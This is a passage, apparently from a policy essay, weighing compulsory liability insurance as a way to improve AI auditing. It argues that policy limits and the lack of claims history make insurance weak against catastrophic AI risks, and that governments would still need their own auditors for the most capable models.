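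AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. This incentive is strong only if the insurer bears most of the loss itself, which may not be true of AIUC. An insurer would also gather claims from many vendors and could learn which certificates are associated with fewer losses.

An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. The free insurance that comes with Cyber Essentials pays up to 25,000 pounds, so the insurer loses no more from an attack that costs a firm ten million pounds than from one that costs 25,000. The same problem would be far larger for catastrophic AI risks. No insurer has enough capital to cover the worst cases, and there are no past claims on which to base a premium. Insurance could improve the auditing of refund agents, where losses are frequent and limited, but governments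 would still need assigned auditors or inspectors of their own for the most capable models.
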